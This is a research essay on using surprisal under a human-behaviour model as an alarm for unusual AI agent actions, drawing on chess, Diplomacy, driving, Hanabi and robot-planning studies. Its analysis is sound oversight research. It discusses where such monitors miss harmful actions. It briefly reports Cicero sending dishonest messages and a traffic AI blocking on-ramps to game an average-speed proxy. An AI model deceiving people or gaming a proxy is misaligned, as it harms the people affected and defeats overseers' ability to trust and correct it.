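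Suppose that 499 of the 500 email replies are ways of saying thanks, and the other one agrees to pay an invoice. All 500 strings have the same probability, so the invoice reply gets the same value as the rest on every score in the table. If the overseer instead adds up the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing, thanking the sender has a surprisal of 0.7 nats and agreeing to pay has 6.9. Scoring by meaning therefore removes hundreds of false alarms and singles out the invoice reply, which is the one worth checking.

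The overseer needs a way to decide which strings count as the same action. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel, 2024) replaces P(a) with a sum of the probabilities of all the alternatives, each multiplied by its similarity to a on a scale from 0 to 1. In tests of how well this predicts the time people take to read each word, similarity of meaning improved on ordinary surprisal in two of four datasets. The benefit was modest, and reading a word is far simpler than judging an action. The choice of similarity measure also matters a great deal, because a command to delete one folder can differ by a single character from a command to delete everything.

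For code, researchers can compare what programs do. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) samples many programs from a model, runs them on the same inputs and groups those with identical results. It estimates each group's probability as the group's share of the samples. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) uses similar groups but notes that tests can only approximate equivalence, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. *Functional Entropy* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether programs behave alike.

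These papers group programs to predict whether code is correct, and none measures distance from human programmers. An alarm would have to sample from a model of human behavior, and sampling measures the probability of rare actions poorly. If none of 1,000 samples matches the agent's action, the overseer can conclude only that the action's probability is probably below 0.3 percent (a surprisal above 5.8 nats). Tests on outputs can also miss what matters most to the overseer. Unless the tests record everything a program does, a program that returns the right answer but also copies private files to a stranger would be grouped with a harmless one.

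### Blunder or strong move?

Surprisal alone can't distinguish a terrible move from a brilliant one. Suppose the three popular moves in the four-move position give winning chances of 50, 48 and 45 percent, so human play averages about 49 percent. If the odd move gives 5 percent, it is a blunder, and if it gives 70 percent, it is a strong move that people miss. Its surprisal is 9.2 nats either way. If the alarm also reported the difference from average human play, −44 or +21 percentage points, the overseer would know which of the two to expect. The alarm could also block apparent blunders automatically, leaving the overseer more time to review the strong moves.

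Zaidi and Guerzhoy found that people seem to admire strong moves that a weaker player would underrate, but a value estimate does not explain such a move. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) notes that an engine's evaluation shows which move it rates highest but not the ideas behind that move. An overseer who learns that a baffling move raises the winning chances to 70 percent still has to trust the engine without understanding the move.

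In chess, people can check an unusual move with a strong engine that did not choose it. In most other work, the only estimate of an action's value may be the agent's own. The agent picked the action because that estimate was high, so nearly every odd action will look strong.

Even an independent estimate is least trustworthy for improbable actions, because its designers will usually have checked it against ordinary behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulation in which an AI system controls some of the cars. Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. But when the AI was trained to maximize average speed, its cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but left everyone on the ramps stuck. On the true goal of short commutes, the result was about 25 times worse than with a standard model of human driving. People almost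 never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the action would have had a high surprisal, but with average speed as the value estimate, it would have looked like a strong move that people miss.

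## How do game-playing agents stay close to human play?

An anchored agent is penalized by lambda times its policy's KL divergence from a human model, but it can still choose odd actions. An exact formula for its best policy shows how much better an odd action must be before the agent prefers it.

As before, P(a) and Q(a) are the human model's and the agent's probabilities for action a. Let V(a) be the agent's estimate of the action's value, such as the chance of winning after a chess move. Writing λ for lambda, the agent chooses Q to maximize

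Σ Q(a) V(a) − λ Σ Q(a) ln [Q(a) / P(a)]

The best policy is

Q\*(a) = P(a) exp(V(a) / λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, rearrange the formula to get V(a) = λ ln [Q\*(a) / P(a)] + λ ln Z, and put that into the expression above it. The expression becomes λ ln Z − λ KL(Q‖Q\*). Its first part doesn't depend on Q. The divergence in the second part is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals Q\*.

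Suppose half of people would play one move and one person in 10,000 would play another. The human model gives the common move 5,000 times the probability of the rare one, so their surprisals differ by the natural logarithm of 5,000, or about 8.5. The agent will play the rare move more often than the common one only if the rare move's value is higher by more than 8.5λ. If value means the chance of winning and λ is 0.1, the rare move's chance of winning has to be more than 85 percentage points higher. If λ is 0.01, it has to be more than 8.5 points higher.

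The result depends sharply on λ, as in the version of the earlier four-move position where the odd move has a 70 percent chance of winning and the most popular move has a 50 percent chance.

| λ | Agent plays the most popular move | Agent plays the odd move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (pure imitation) | 60% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 0.08% |
| 0.03 | 70% | 9% |
| 0.02 | 21% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.001% | 99.999% |

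If the odd move were a blunder with a 5 percent chance of winning, the agent would play it less often than people do at every finite λ. So when an anchored agent regularly makes odd moves, it estimates that they are good, and λ sets a minimum on how good. An alarm could show the overseer this minimum along with the flag, although the minimum is only as reliable as the agent's value estimates.

The penalty also limits the agent's average distance from people, but the limit is loose. For their Diplomacy method, Jacob and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the anchor ends up no greater than the largest possible reward divided by λ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a λ of 0.1, the limit is 10 nats. An agent that always played a move to which the anchor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have a divergence of 9.2 nats, which is within the limit.

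### Tree search with a human model

Chess and Go programs that look ahead with tree search already behave much like anchored agents. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, runs many simulations from the current position. At each point in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

V(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here P(a) is the probability a neural network assigns to the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is the number of those that tried the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P(a) that the search has rarely tried. After the last simulation, the program plays each move with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it.

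DeepMind's engineers designed AlphaZero's search rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately maximizes average value minus λ times a KL divergence from the network's policy. In a long search, λ is roughly c/√N, where N is the number of simulations and c is a constant, so running four times as many simulations halves the weight on staying close to the network's policy. Because AlphaZero's network learned from self-play, the search stays close to the program's own style of play. Replacing the network with a model of human play keeps the search close to human play instead.

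Tree search uses the human-first divergence, which penalizes the agent for neglecting popular moves. This changes the solution to λP(a) / (α − V(a)), where α makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the four-move position with a λ of 0.1, the agent would play the odd move 52 percent of the time, compared with 0.08 percent under the agent-first penalty. Jacob and colleagues say the direction hardly mattered in their applications, but they measured playing strength and how often the agent's top choice matched a person's, and neither would show much about very rare moves.

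A short search would probably miss the unusual move anyway. With c set to 2, the bonus for an untried 1-in-10,000 move is only 0.0014 after 50 simulations, so the search won't try it unless the program's initial estimate of the move's value is already about as high as the best move's score. Human-like search therefore plays like a human partly because the search is short.

Jacob and colleagues tested such a search with 50 simulations per move, using the Maia chess models and a network they had trained on about 73,000 professional Go games. With the best of the several values of c they tried for each model, accuracy at predicting the moves of chess players rated 1900 rose from 53.2 to 54.3 percent, and accuracy for Go professionals rose from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. The gain for chess players rated 1100 was only 0.2 points. When c was too small, the search followed its value estimates too closely,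 and accuracy fell below that of the human model alone (to 52.4 percent for the 1900-rated players). This probably explains why Maia's creators, who used a standard engine's settings, found that search made predictions worse.

The search also made the models much stronger. In matches of 1,000 games against the same model without search, some settings won more than 90 percent and still predicted human moves better than that model did. Both can improve together because models that only imitate people play worse than the people they imitate. Maia's model of 1900-rated players plays hundreds of rating points below them, so a little search makes it both stronger and more like them. Jacob and colleagues did not test the models with search against people.

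Search improves predictions most for the strongest players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, evaluated each with the Stockfish engine, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using those evaluations. In blitz games by players rated 3000 or more, the average surprisal of the human moves fell by 18.5 percent, and accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. With slower games included, surprisal fell by 21.9 percent for these players and 4.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900. It fell by less than 1 percent for players rated 2500 to 2800, but Carlson had engine evaluations for only a small part of the games in that range, so this figure understates what search could add.

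Carlson also found that most of the play in Lichess's records of top players is not human. Official bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made 76 to 98 percent of the moves in the unfiltered data above a rating of 3000. A model of elite players trained on those records would learn to treat engine moves as normal, so an alarm based on it would miss the moves it is supposed to catch.

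Two other systems make the pull toward human play adjustable. According to Carlson, Allie, the chess model that reads a game as a sequence of moves, runs more simulations when it predicts that a person would think for longer. Grill and colleagues' result implies that these extra simulations weaken the pull on those moves. The Go program KataGo has had a network trained on human games since July 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, users can set the rank of the players it imitates, or the year for professionals. A later release added a configuration that keeps some human style while playing at a level described in the release notes as "possibly mildly-superhuman".

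In the announcement thread, *KataGo v1.15.x*, users asked about using the network to guess a player's rank. The poster who had released the network suggested giving extremely surprising moves less weight, and was not confident that it could be trusted on them. An alarm would rely on the network for those same moves.

### Diplomacy: predicting people without copying them

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. They write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit can support another player's attack, so most progress depends on cooperation, although only one player can win outright. In the *no-press* version, players can't send messages, so they signal with support orders.

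In this game, the value of an order depends on what six other people are ordering at the same moment, so ordinary tree search doesn't work. Jacob and colleagues' method, *piKL*, instead simulates the current turn over many rounds. It first takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from the human model. In each round, every simulated player chooses among its actions using the exponential formula above, where an action's value is its average result against the other players' choices so far. The agent's final policy is the average of its policies over all rounds.

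With a λ of 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the human model did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against copies of that model. With a λ of 0.001, it scored about 5 percent higher than unanchored search and predicted human orders about 6 percent better. A little anchoring improved play because a player who misjudges what people will do gets poor results from them.

DORA, an earlier agent, was trained by self-play without any human data. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, it did very well with copies of itself but badly with anyone else, because many conventions for cooperating can work and self-play may not find the ones people use. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA's top choice matched only 29.1 percent of human orders.

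*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called Diplodocus, trained by combining piKL with self-play. Its planning method, DiL-piKL, replaces the single λ with a range. In each simulated round, each player draws a λ of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 at random. The agent therefore plans for a mixture of players, some who follow human habits closely and others who mostly pursue their own advantage.

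When choosing its own orders, Diplodocus uses the smallest of these λ values, 0.0001. Scores in the game run from 0 to 1, and it will prefer a 1-in-10,000 action to one that half of people would take if it expects to gain as little as 0.00085. It uses a larger λ, 0.01, only on the first turn, which makes its openings more varied and more human. For the rest of the game the anchor has little effect on its orders, so its own play is less close to human play than its model of other players is.

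Human habits still affect Diplodocus's play in other ways. It predicts human-like replies, so it gives a low value to orders that only make sense among copies of itself. It also considers at most 30 actions per player, taken from a network trained in games among anchored players. By the end of training, Diplodocus-High's version of this network still predicted human orders well, while DORA's network had drifted away from human play. But the accuracy of the network that suggests orders does not show how human-like Diplodocus's choices among those suggestions were with a λ of 0.0001.

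Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Four agents played 50 games each. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. An equal share of the points among the seven players would have been about 14 percent.

| Agent | How the other players behaved in its training | Average score | Elo rank among 43 |
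| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Pure imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% | 32 |

The Elo ranks, which account for opponents' strength, cover everyone who played at least five games. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot.

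The most informative comparison is with BRBot, which trained against simulated people but was not penalized for departing from human play. It still scored 10 points more than DORA, while Diplodocus scored only 3 or 4 points more than BRBot. DORA differs from BRBot in other ways too, but the results suggest that most of the benefit comes from predicting people well and much less from acting like them. For the alarm, this means that an agent can work well among people and still make many moves that people would not.

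### Cicero adds conversation

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages between turns. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning to play this version at a human level. Its planner used a form of piKL in which the anchor, a model of human play, used both the conversation and the board. If France has promised to support an attack, the anchor assigns that support a higher probability, and the planner then adjusts that probability based on what France would gain by keeping or breaking the promise.

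Cicero's plan controls the messages it sends, according to its developer, Meta AI. The company further trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model on more than 40,000 human games. It also developed software to label the messages in these games with the moves they referred to, so that the model learned to write messages that fit a given plan. During a game, Cicero first predicts what everyone will do. It then tells other players about its plans and proposes moves that would work well with its own.

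Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, sending an average of 130 messages per game. According to Meta AI's *AI Gameplay* page, it averaged more than twice its opponents' score and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. Observers can understand an unusual order more easily if the agent has announced it and given a reason, but surprisal doesn't take these messages into account. The messages help only when they are honest, and Cicero sometimes sent dishonest ones.

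### Driving agents since 2025

Self-play has the same weakness in driving as in Diplomacy. Cars that learn only to reach their destinations without crashing can settle on driving habits that work with other such cars but not with people.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated drivers to stay close to a human model in two ways. It used the usual KL penalty, and it rewarded each action by a weight times the log of the action's probability under the human model, which is equivalent to a penalty proportional to surprisal. The resulting drivers scored 0.741 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model tested, which was far slower to run.

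Penalizing surprisal as well as KL divergence makes an agent more conventional than the people it learned from. If the surprisal penalty has weight α and the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy for a single decision is proportional to P(a) raised to the power 1 + α/β, times exp(V(a)/β). Equal weights therefore square the human probabilities. If the four moves in the chess example were equally good, the agent would choose the most popular one 78 percent of the time, up from 60 percent, and the odd one about once in 46 million decisions.

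Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human data an anchor needs. They trained a small imitation policy on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained drivers from scratch by self-play, with a penalty for diverging from that policy, over the equivalent of about 60 years of simulated driving. They tested these drivers by placing one in each of 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, where all the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

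Drivers trained by self-play alone caused collisions in 2.1 percent of scenes, compared with 0.7 percent for anchored drivers and 0.6 percent with three hours of human data. Anchored drivers' collisions were also less violent, with 2 percent involving a change of speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 percent for drivers trained by self-play alone. Anchored drivers took longer to arrive (64 time steps on average instead of 38), kept larger gaps and gave way at intersections. They also left the road more often, in 1.4 percent of scenes instead of 0.6 percent.

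These are large gains from very little data. However, the recorded road users could not react to the car, and Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that performance on real roads is still unknown. Greater realism also did not guarantee greater safety in their results. The leading imitation model scored higher on realism than the anchored drivers, 0.755 against 0.725, but caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes.

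A human model trained on only 30 minutes of driving would make a poor alarm. At ten actions per second, that is about 18,000 actions, so an action that drivers take once in 10,000 would appear about twice. The penalty still works because, unlike the alarm, it depends mostly on the human model being accurate about common behavior, such as how fast people approach an intersection.

### Hanabi with human partners

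The card game Hanabi is a closer test of whether people understand an agent, because teammates have to interpret each other's actions. In the two-player version, the partners try to play cards of five colors in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. Hints are limited and can name only a color or a number, so the player who receives one has to work out why their partner gave it.

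Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built an agent for this game called piKL3, in three steps:

1. They trained an imitation policy on about 235,000 human games. They then used piKL with λ values around 1, 2, 5 and 10 to generate new games, and trained a second model on those to represent players of different skill.
2. They used reinforcement learning to train a good partner for these simulated players, with a λ of 0.1 pulling it toward the imitation policy.
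3. During games with people, they ran a search to catch serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

Rewards here are points, so with a λ of 0.1, an action that 1 in 10,000 people would choose must earn 0.85 more points than one that half of people would choose in order to overtake it. The pull in the second step is meant to stop the agent from exploiting flaws in the simulated players. Without it, reinforcement learning might find a strange action that makes a simulated partner play slightly better but would only confuse a real one. The search in the third step uses a λ of 2, but its anchor is the agent from the second step rather than a human model.

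In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played with piKL3, with a human expert, and with BR-BC, an agent trained as a partner for the plain imitation policy without any penalty. The volunteers did not know who their partner was, and both agents paused before acting to hide that they were AI. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Volunteers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
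| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The overall difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error. In the second experiment, experts alternated between the agents for up to 20 games, this time knowing which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with BR-BC, and got a perfect score in 32 percent of games with piKL3 and 23 percent with BR-BC. The p-values were 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games, so the advantage of anchoring is likely but not certain.

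The human experts' results may matter more for the alarm. Beginners averaged 9.1 points with experts, whose play was human by definition, while experts averaged 23.1 with each other. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts do well together because they share a few well-known sets of conventions. A beginner who doesn't know those conventions may misread an expert's hint. The groups are small and beginners also make more mistakes, but the result fits the idea that an action can puzzle a less skilled observer even when it is typical of skilled people and an alarm based on expert play would not flag it.

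### Did people understand the agents' moves?

The studies of game-playing agents measured how well the agents played, predicted people, and cooperated with them. The driving studies measured safety and realism. None tested whether observers could correctly say what a move was for. A good Hanabi score suggests that the partners understood each other, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the person understanding the agent and how much came from the agent predicting the person.

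The most direct evidence about observers comes from an evaluation that Bakhtin and colleagues ran after their Diplomacy tournament. They gave three expert players 28 games each, seven by each of the four agents, without saying which agent was which. All three experts picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like, and the one they would most like to cooperate with, though not always the same version. The first expert thought Diplodocus-High was the most human ("A boring human, but a human nonetheless") but Diplodocus-Low was the strongest.

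The experts disagreed much more about individual agents. Diplodocus-Low came third in the tournament. The first expert called its strength "Exceptional", while the second called it "Very weak" and complained that it abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures". The experts also seem to have underrated BRBot, which finished sixth of 43. One called it fairly weak and another middling, though the first expert noticed that its results were better than the impression it gave. Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement, but experienced players who could study whole games clearly found it hard to tell how good an unfamiliar style was.

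They had less trouble judging DORA, the agent furthest from human play. All three called it poor or very weak, and the first described its opening as Russia as "bonkers". DORA's 13 percent score, slightly below an equal share, suggests that they were broadly right. The agent's unusual play did not stop the overseers from judging it soundly, perhaps because so much of that play was bad.

The third expert wrote that Diplodocus-Low makes some plays "you would not expect from a human player" but that are stronger than a human's. An alarm would probably flag these moves, but this expert believed they were good. The second expert may have been looking at similar moves when describing questionable adventures. Because the experts commented on whole games, their answers don't show whether the orders they misjudged had the highest surprisal.

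## Do people fail to understand actions they did not expect?

Robotics researchers have asked people about single actions instead of whole games, and found that people struggle more to understand behavior they did not expect. But the studies are small, and the researchers tend to count an action as inexplicable both when the viewer can't see its purpose and when the viewer simply disapproves of it.

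In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues model how people make sense of robots' task plans, which they believe was the first attempt to do so. They assume that people match each action to a task, such as collecting or storing something. An action is inexplicable if the viewer can't match it to any task, and a plan's *explicability* is the share of its actions that the viewer can match.

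Their example is a rover that has to put a resource into storage and observe two places. After picking up a resource near the storage area, the rover drives off in another direction. The viewer expected it to go to the storage area, but can guess that it is heading for one of the places it has to observe. Then it turns back before getting there, which the viewer neither expected nor can explain.

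Zhang and colleagues then showed 13 people videos of a real robot building towers of blocks. Some of the blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. The robot's least-effort plan was sometimes to make extra moves with light blocks and leave a heavy one where it was. This looked wasteful to viewers who didn't know about the weights. For each of eight towers, the participants watched the least-effort plan and another plan that the software had chosen partly for its explicability.

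Participants matched 78 percent of the actions in the optimal plans to the task of building a tower, compared with 97 percent in the explicable plans. They also rated how comprehensible each plan was overall on a scale from 1 to 10, averaging 6.92 for the optimal plans and 9.65 for the explicable ones. The difference is large and very unlikely to be chance, but Zhang and colleagues had picked problems where the optimal plan was likely to look odd. Because people could account for most of the actions even in those plans, an alarm that flagged the whole plan would mostly show the overseer ordinary actions.

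The experiment was also easy for the participants, who knew the robot's goal and could choose only one task, "building tower", so it did not test whether they had the right explanation for any particular action. Just telling them which block was heavy would probably have cleared up most of their remaining confusion.

### Distance from the expected plan

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, tested more directly whether distance predicts explicability, using a simulated self-driving car. They asked 20 licensed drivers eight questions about how such a car should behave, for example whether it should signal before changing lanes. From the majority answers, they wrote a second version of the car's planning model to represent what people have in mind, leaving out two questions on which opinion was split. The cheapest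 plans in this second version are the *expected plans*. Their software compares the car's actual plan with the closest expected plan in three ways:

- *Action distance* compares the sets of actions that the two plans use.
- *Causal link distance* compares the links within each plan, where one action creates a condition that the next one needs.
- *State sequence distance* compares the situations the two plans pass through, step by step, and counts any extra steps in the longer plan as completely different.

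All three use the same formula to compare two sets, A and B:

distance = 1 − (number of items in both A and B) / (number of items in A or B or both)

In one of the paper's examples, the expected way to change lanes is to switch on the left signal and then edge left three times. The inexplicable way is to edge left three times and then signal. Both plans use the same two actions, so the action distance is zero. But if each state records only the car's position and whether its signal is on, the plans' states have nothing in common after each of the first three steps and match exactly after the fourth, so the state sequence distance is 0.75.

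The drivers watched simulations of 40 plans, about four drivers to each plan, and marked each action as explicable or inexplicable. This produced 159 ratings, each the share of a plan's actions that one driver found explicable. Kulkarni and colleagues then fitted four kinds of statistical model to predict the ratings from the three distances. The best was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its R² was 0.90, so it accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the ratings. For a delivery robot, with only 40 ratings, the random forest's R² was 0.75.

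These figures probably overstate how well distance predicts explicability. Kulkarni and colleagues report the fit after training and mention no held-out ratings, and a random forest can nearly memorize 40 plans. Ridge regression, the simplest of the four methods, is essentially a weighted sum of the three distances, so it can memorize very little. Its R² was 0.54 for the car and 0.31 for the delivery robot, equivalent to correlations of about 0.73 and 0.56. Distance and explicability are clearly related, but either the distances don't capture much of what people found odd or the relationship is more complicated than a weighted sum.

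A second experiment used new problems, so memorization can't explain its results. For each of 13 driving problems, ten people rated the car's most efficient plan and the plan that the software predicted would be most explicable. The explicable plan got the higher average rating on all 13. If the two plans were equally explicable, that would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries. In a test with eight delivery problems, nine people also rated the explicable plans higher.

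In the delivery problems, the robot's most efficient plan carried a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, and people gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices. This clearly saves a trip, but people presumably objected to the risk of a spill. Similarly, a driver who sees a turn signal come on after a lane change knows what the signal is for, and that it is too late. An overseer could block either action immediately. Ratings like these therefore exaggerate how often people fail to understand unexpected actions.

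### What a person would do and what people expect of a robot

The robot studies measure how far an action is from what observers expect the robot to do, while the alarm measures how far it is from what a person would do in the robot's place. Sreedharan and colleagues separate the two in their formal framework, with one model that people use to plan their own behavior and another for their beliefs about the robot. They define explicability using only the second.

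People's expectations can differ from the predictions of a model of human behavior. All 20 drivers in the simulated car study said that a self-driving car should signal before changing lanes. But people often forget to signal, so a model trained on recordings of human driving would give an unsignaled lane change a fairly high probability, and the alarm would not flag it. The alarm could also flag actions that people have come to expect. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot waiter that can't pass between two tables and has to go around them. Customers expect it to take the direct route, as a human waiter would. Regular customers would learn to expect the detour, but the alarm would keep flagging it.

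A model of human behavior is probably the best substitute for an overseer's expectations when the overseer is new, because people who know little about a machine have little besides human behavior to judge it by. The 2016 driving paper suggests that a passenger may find a car's sharp, precisely calculated lane change reckless because they assume the car has only a human driver's abilities. Engineers could track how expectations change with experience by occasionally asking overseers to guess the agent's next action and training a second model on the guesses.

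However, people can get used to a machine without understanding it. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that takes a long route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. After its first few steps, only one route to the goal remains, so an observer can predict the rest of the route without knowing why the robot chose it.

The 2020 paper on environment design assumes that an odd plan surprises people less each time it is repeated. If 80 percent of the surprise remains after each visit to the restaurant, only about a tenth is left after ten visits. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but the assumption seems plausible. A customer who no longer notices the robot's detour may still have no idea why it happens. By then, a model of the customer's expectations would treat the detour as normal, while a model of human behavior would still flag it. One advantage of the human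 model for oversight is that it keeps flagging odd actions after the overseer has gotten used to them.

### Hanabi partners that people could not read

Hanabi players depend on reading each other's hints, so a partner they can't understand is a practical problem. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two AI partners, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, including some common human conventions. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, with a training method meant to make it work well with partners it has not trained with.

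The teams' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust, reliability and whether they understood the agent's intentions. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned partner unpredictable and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

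We would expect this from the alarm's second link if Other-Play is further from human play than SmartBot is. That seems likely, since only SmartBot has human conventions built in, but the study did not measure either agent's distance from human play. The two agents also differ in many other ways.

The results were less simple in a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), in which 241 people each played with two of eight agents. None of the agents had learned by imitating people, but some of the learned agents, called *off-belief* agents, received some of the highest ratings, above SmartBot's. The simplest off-belief agent plays almost entirely on the facts of the game, such as the color named in a hint, and doesn't look for a hidden message in its partner's choice of hint. Each later version plans for a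 partner who plays like the version before it.

People can follow literal play without knowing any conventions, so imitating people isn't the only way to make an agent easy to understand. But literal play may be close to how most people, especially beginners, play Hanabi. If so, distance from a human model could have predicted these ratings.

The ratings also cover more than understanding, since each is the sum of six answers about teamwork, trust, predictability, expected performance, and how well the player and the agent understood each other. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the agent was surprisingly low, at 0.20.

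The most useful data for an alarm came from a button that players could press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43 percent of the presses after the agent played a card, the card was already known to be unplayable. In 13 percent of the presses after a discard, the agent had thrown away a card already known to be playable. A person can recognize both mistakes from information already in the game, so these moves were bad rather than inscrutable. The remaining presses could include other mistakes, moves the player could not understand, and good moves whose point the player missed.

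Scoring all of these moves with a human model of Hanabi would show whether high surprisal predicts the button presses. Siu and colleagues considered a similar comparison, between each agent's overall mix of actions and that of a reference agent, but left it out because they would have had to justify their choice of reference. Agents trained on human games, including piKL3, would have been natural candidates, but their developers had not released them.

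Siu and colleagues also point out that an AI teammate could lose its partner's trust by making a strong move that at first looks like a mistake, as move 37 did. They suggest either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining the moves to people beforehand.

### Surprising moves that people came to understand

Chess players often learn to admire moves they would not have found. Zaidi and Guerzhoy's classifier was 79 percent accurate at identifying the moves that Lichess users called brilliant. They also tracked how their two engines' estimates of the winning chances for these moves changed with longer search. After searching only ten positions, the strong engine tended to give the brilliant moves lower winning chances than the other annotated moves. With more search, its estimates for the brilliant moves rose above those for the others. Estimates from Maia, the human-like engine, started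 very low for the brilliant moves and stayed well below the strong engine's however long Maia searched.

The merit of a brilliant move tends to appear only several moves later. An overseer who has only a few seconds may mistake such a move for a blunder but might understand it given ten minutes. The Lichess users were annotating games in study collections, so they could take as long as they liked. But they had usually understood the moves they called brilliant, so their annotations can't show how often people understand surprising moves.

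The 79 percent figure may also be a little high for new annotators. Zaidi and Guerzhoy held out individual moves at random, but the 820 brilliant moves came from only 158 study collections. The training and test data could therefore both reflect the same person's taste.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people chess moves that even the best players would not expect. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero's internal workings and kept those that were new to human chess and teachable. Four grandmasters tried puzzles that relied on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles of the same kind.

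| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their average rose from 24 percent to about 46 percent. But there were few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 12 per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the fourth player's gain a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues taught all four players, so there was no untaught group for comparison, and some of the improvement could have come from practice or from learning that the answers to these puzzles tend to be strange.

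Still, the results suggest that some moves stop being inscrutable once somebody demonstrates the idea behind them, though learning the idea takes effort. The participants were among the people best equipped to understand AlphaZero, yet they got more than half of the later puzzles wrong even after studying its solutions. An overseer who receives a flag in the middle of a task would have much less help.

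Finding the right move does not prove understanding either. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the same move as AlphaZero, a pawn advance to the square g4, but missed a finer idea behind it. If this grandmaster had been overseeing AlphaZero, the move would have looked normal, and they would probably have approved it without realizing they had missed that idea.

### Words that slow readers down

The most precise measurements of how surprisal affects people come from studies of reading. Researchers record how long people spend on each word of a text and use a language model to calculate the word's surprisal. The language model is a human model here because it learned from text people wrote and estimates how likely a writer is to use each word next. Words with higher surprisal generally take longer to read.

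Slower reading is a sign of effort, but people usually still understand the word a fraction of a second later. So this research supports only a weaker version of the second link, that unexpected things take more work to understand. Its most relevant finding for an alarm is about which model to use.

In earlier work, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) describes this finding as consistent but reports the opposite for larger models. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, investigated the reversal by comparing models that differed in size and amount of training data. Most models of a modern size matched reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, which is very little by current standards.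 With further training, their surprisal diverged from human expectations. Oh concludes that the huge amount of training data is mainly responsible for the poorer match, although a model also needs a certain size to capture what readers expect.

A likely reason is that millions of people wrote the training text, so a model trained on it can give high probabilities to names, facts and technical phrases that would slow down any single reader. This makes the model better at predicting what people write but worse at predicting what one person finds surprising.

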